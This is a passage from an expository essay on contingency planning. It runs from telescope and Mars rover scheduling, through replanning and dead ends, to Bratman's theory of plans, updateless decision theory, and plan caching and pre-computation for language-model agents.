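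Their program uses the hour before twilight to prepare for breaks in the schedule. Suppose an observation starts at time 9 and takes 10 units, give or take 2. The second can then start between 17 and 21. If it takes 12 units, give or take 4, it ends between 25 and 37. If the third has to start by 31, half of the possible finishing times are too late, so the program puts the chance of a break there at one half. It multiplies this by the chance that the schedule gets that far. After finding the most probable break of the night, the program uses the scheduler to generate an alternative that starts from that point and adds it as a branch. It then looks for the next most probable break.

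Drummond and colleagues tested the program on a schedule of 116 observations, with timing data from an observatory in Arizona. Without branches, the schedule had a 40 per cent chance of breaking 14 per cent of the way through the night, and a 40 per cent chance of lasting to the end. With ten branches, it lasted for 96 per cent of the night on average over 1,000 simulated runs. The schedule's size grew only in proportion to the number of branches, although there were about 10^57 possible schedules. Finding a schedule takes about a minute, so the program can add some fifty branches in an hour.

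This worked because a few breaks accounted for most of the risk and the alternative schedules were no more fragile than the original. Drummond and colleagues name both as conditions for the method, and add that the original schedule must have room for improvement. The durations in their data varied by only about 2.5 per cent, and in further simulations the results got worse as the variation grew. The simulator drew its durations from the same averages and spreads that the program used, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when those estimates are wrong. Clouds and wind can also break a schedule, and the system deals with them by rescheduling during the night.

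Probability alone is a sensible guide for the telescope, since one break wastes roughly as much time as another. When some failures matter more than others, a planner also has to weigh their importance. Onder and Pollack (1997), in *Handling Contingency Selection Using Goal Values*, multiply the probability of a failure by the value of the goals it would prevent. In their example, a factory has to process parts and paint them, and these goals are worth 100 and 560. The initial plan ships every part, but 30 per cent are flawed and should be rejected, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Painting fails 5 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 560 = 28. Their planner, Mahinur, therefore deals with the flawed parts first, adding an inspection and a branch that rejects them. If painting were worth more than 600, it would deal with the painting first.

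Mahinur treats all failures as equally hard to recover from at run time, so it leaves out much of what R − P is meant to measure. A failure the agent could fix in a moment gets the same priority as one it could never fix, if the two are equally likely and affect the same goals.

Choosing contingencies this way still made planning much more efficient. In a test with a target success rate of 87.5 per cent, the earlier planner C-Buridan examined 1,317 partial plans, while Mahinur examined 106. At 93.75 per cent, C-Buridan ran out of memory, while Mahinur examined 336. Nearly all the running time was spent constructing the branches rather than working out which failure to plan for, and construction time grew exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Conditional, Probabilistic Planning*, Onder and Pollack later reported improvements of several orders of magnitude over planners that didn't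 select their failure points in a principled way.

### Branches for a Mars rover

The problem is harder for a rover. Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues note in *Incremental Contingency Planning* (2003) that it is uncertain how long a Mars rover's task will take, how much energy or data storage it will need, and exactly where the rover is. NASA's first rover, Sojourner, followed a fixed sequence of timed commands in 1997. This was safe, but failed plans left the rover idle for an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

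Branches could recover some of that time, but a rover can't have many, because engineers have to check each plan in detailed simulations before sending it, and both the radio link and the rover's storage are limited. Dearden and colleagues therefore add branches one at a time, a method summarised in Yates's (2003) *Review of "Incremental Contingency Planning"*. The planner first makes a plan without branches, assuming that every action has its most likely effect. It then adds each branch where it would bring the greatest benefit, allowing for the chance that the rover will use it.

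A plan should branch where the agent can still change course, which isn't necessarily where the plan is most likely to fail. Suppose a rover will probably run out of energy at the end of a long drive to a distant rock. A branch at that point is useless, because a rover without energy can't do anything else. The branch should come before the drive, when the rover can check its battery and choose a nearer rock instead.

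Adding the best branch at each step doesn't always produce the best set of branches, since two branches may be valuable only together. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, give an algorithm that finds the best plan with at most k branches, but it is practical only for smaller problems.

A user can set the acceptable risk instead of the number of branches. Control Engineering's *Planning algorithms for automatic contingency planning* describes a planner from MIT and the Australian National University that adds contingency plans, and conditions for switching to them, while guaranteeing that the risk of failure stays below the user's limit. Brian Williams, an MIT professor, told the magazine that anyone who planned for every possible contingency would "go nuts".

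### When replanning is enough

FF-Replan, a planner by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004 without preparing for any contingencies. It treats a problem with chance outcomes as if nothing were uncertain. One version assumes that each action has its most likely result, while another assumes that the planner can choose among the possible results. FF-Replan then finds an ordinary plan and follows it until something unexpected happens, when it plans again from the new state. It also did best on the problems from the 2006 competition, although it wasn't an official entrant.

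In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux attributed this success to the kind of problems used in the competitions. In many of them, an agent could always recover from bad luck, so it lost little by waiting to see what happened. Planning ahead matters when an action can lead to a dead end (a state from which the agent can't reach the goal) and a different choice would have made that less likely.

"Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning" gives the example of a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If they call for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down without it, they have a 40 per cent chance of falling and breaking their neck. A planner that assumes it can choose the outcome of each action will choose to climb, because that plan is shorter, and replanning cannot help if the person falls.

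In another of their problems, a car has an even chance of getting a flat tyre on every move. The shortest route has no spare tyres, while a longer one has a spare at every stop, so a car that takes it always arrives. If the short route takes ten moves, the car completes it only once in 512 attempts, because it must avoid a flat on each of the first nine. FF-Replan chooses the short route, so its chance of success falls exponentially as the problem gets bigger.

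Dead ends are a reason to think before taking an irreversible step, but the agent can do that thinking at run time. The person on the roof has time to consider the fall before starting to climb, so they don't need a stored response to a broken neck. The agent needs to prepare a response in advance only if it won't have time to think just before the step.

### Things that have to be in place beforehand

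Some responses are possible only if the agent has prepared for them. A driver with a flat tyre may know what to do and still be stranded without a spare. Dabija gives the examples of an umbrella and a set of maps for an alternative route. He also notes that hospitals have a limited number of ventilators, so there may be a wait for one.

Preparing here means acting in the world, so it uses different resources from those Ginsberg counts. A spare tyre takes up room in the boot but no memory, and one spare will do for a flat on any road. Carrying one can be sensible even for a driver who leaves all thinking about what to do until a tyre goes flat.

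### When the agent would later choose differently

Dabija assumed that a response worked out on the spot is never worse than a prepared one, if time and other resources allow. One exception is that long reasoning can sometimes lead a program into error. Philosophers have found another, in which the agent thinks clearly at the later time but still does worse than if it had decided in advance.

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people make plans partly because they have little time to deliberate when they have to act, and partly because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. He described plans as partial, so somebody may decide on Monday to drive to the airport on Thursday and leave the route open. He also described them as fairly stable, because a sensible person doesn't reopen the question without a reason. Such a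 plan stores very little, but it narrows what is left to decide.

In a later essay, Bratman discussed temptation using the example of Ann, who likes beer and likes to read a good book after dinner. She knows that she won't be able to concentrate if she has more than one beer. Before and after dinner, she thinks that one beer and the book make the better evening, but at the table she would rather have a second beer. More thinking at the table won't help, because her preference has changed. Bratman argued that she should stick to her plan to have only one, since she would later regret giving it up.

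Bratman didn't think this applied to every earlier intention. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a person a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and the money arrives before the time comes to drink it. Bratman held that drinking it would then be irrational, because the person would gain nothing by drinking and would not regret refusing.

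Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives much more weight to the earlier point of view. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything, rather than the action that is best given what it has observed. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails.

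Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only loses $100. An agent that judges each action by its current beliefs will therefore refuse, and a predictor that foresees this will never pay it, whereas an updateless agent will pay the $100. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether paying is rational, but anyone who accepts the evaluation made before the toss has a reason other than speed to decide in advance.

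A policy in this sense is a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition. In 2010, Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses the whole policy at once, because it may need to coordinate its actions across different observations. But the agent doesn't have to store that policy. When it sees the coin land tails, it can work out which policy was best before the toss and take that policy's action for tails. It only has to remember the beliefs and values it started with.

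The computation may still be infeasible. With forty sensors and one action there are 2^(2^40) policies, so no agent could compare them all. An updateless agent with limited resources would need to work out its action without listing the alternatives. This problem applies to thinking at run time as well as to storing responses in advance.

### Preparing language-model agents

Language models have made caching economical again, because additional reasoning costs money and keeps the user waiting. In *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025), Qizheng Zhang, Michael Wornow and Kunle Olukotun describe an agent that saves its plans. After completing a task, the agent removes the details specific to that task and stores the rest as a template, under a keyword for that type of task. When a request with the same keyword arrives, a small model fills in the template. If there is no match, a larger and more expensive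 model makes a new plan.

In their tests, this cut costs by about half and waiting time by about a quarter, with little loss of accuracy. They argue that storing complete answers and reusing them for similar requests suits such agents less well, because two requests can be worded almost identically and still need different data. Reusing an answer in that case is the same kind of mistake as putting the block back each time the baby moves it.

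An agent can also start thinking before it knows the question. Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested this in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). They split mathematics problems into a background text and a question. The model first read only the background and wrote down inferences that might be useful. When the question came, it needed about a fifth as much computation to reach the same accuracy. With ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming computation costs ten times as much while a user is waiting.

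Preparation helped more when the question was easier to predict from the background, as the coverage calculation would suggest. When the model could think at length after seeing the question, preparation no longer helped much and sometimes made the results slightly worse. The researchers suspected that in those cases the prepared notes distracted the model with irrelevant material.

*Speculative Actions* (2025) describes a system that prepares only one step ahead. While an agent waits for a slow model or tool, a faster model predicts what comes next, and the system starts work based on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the work. The predictions were right up to 55 per cent of the time, which was enough to shorten the wait noticeably. A wrong prediction wastes some computation but doesn't commit the agent to a bad action, as long as the system can undo any step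 it takes in advance.
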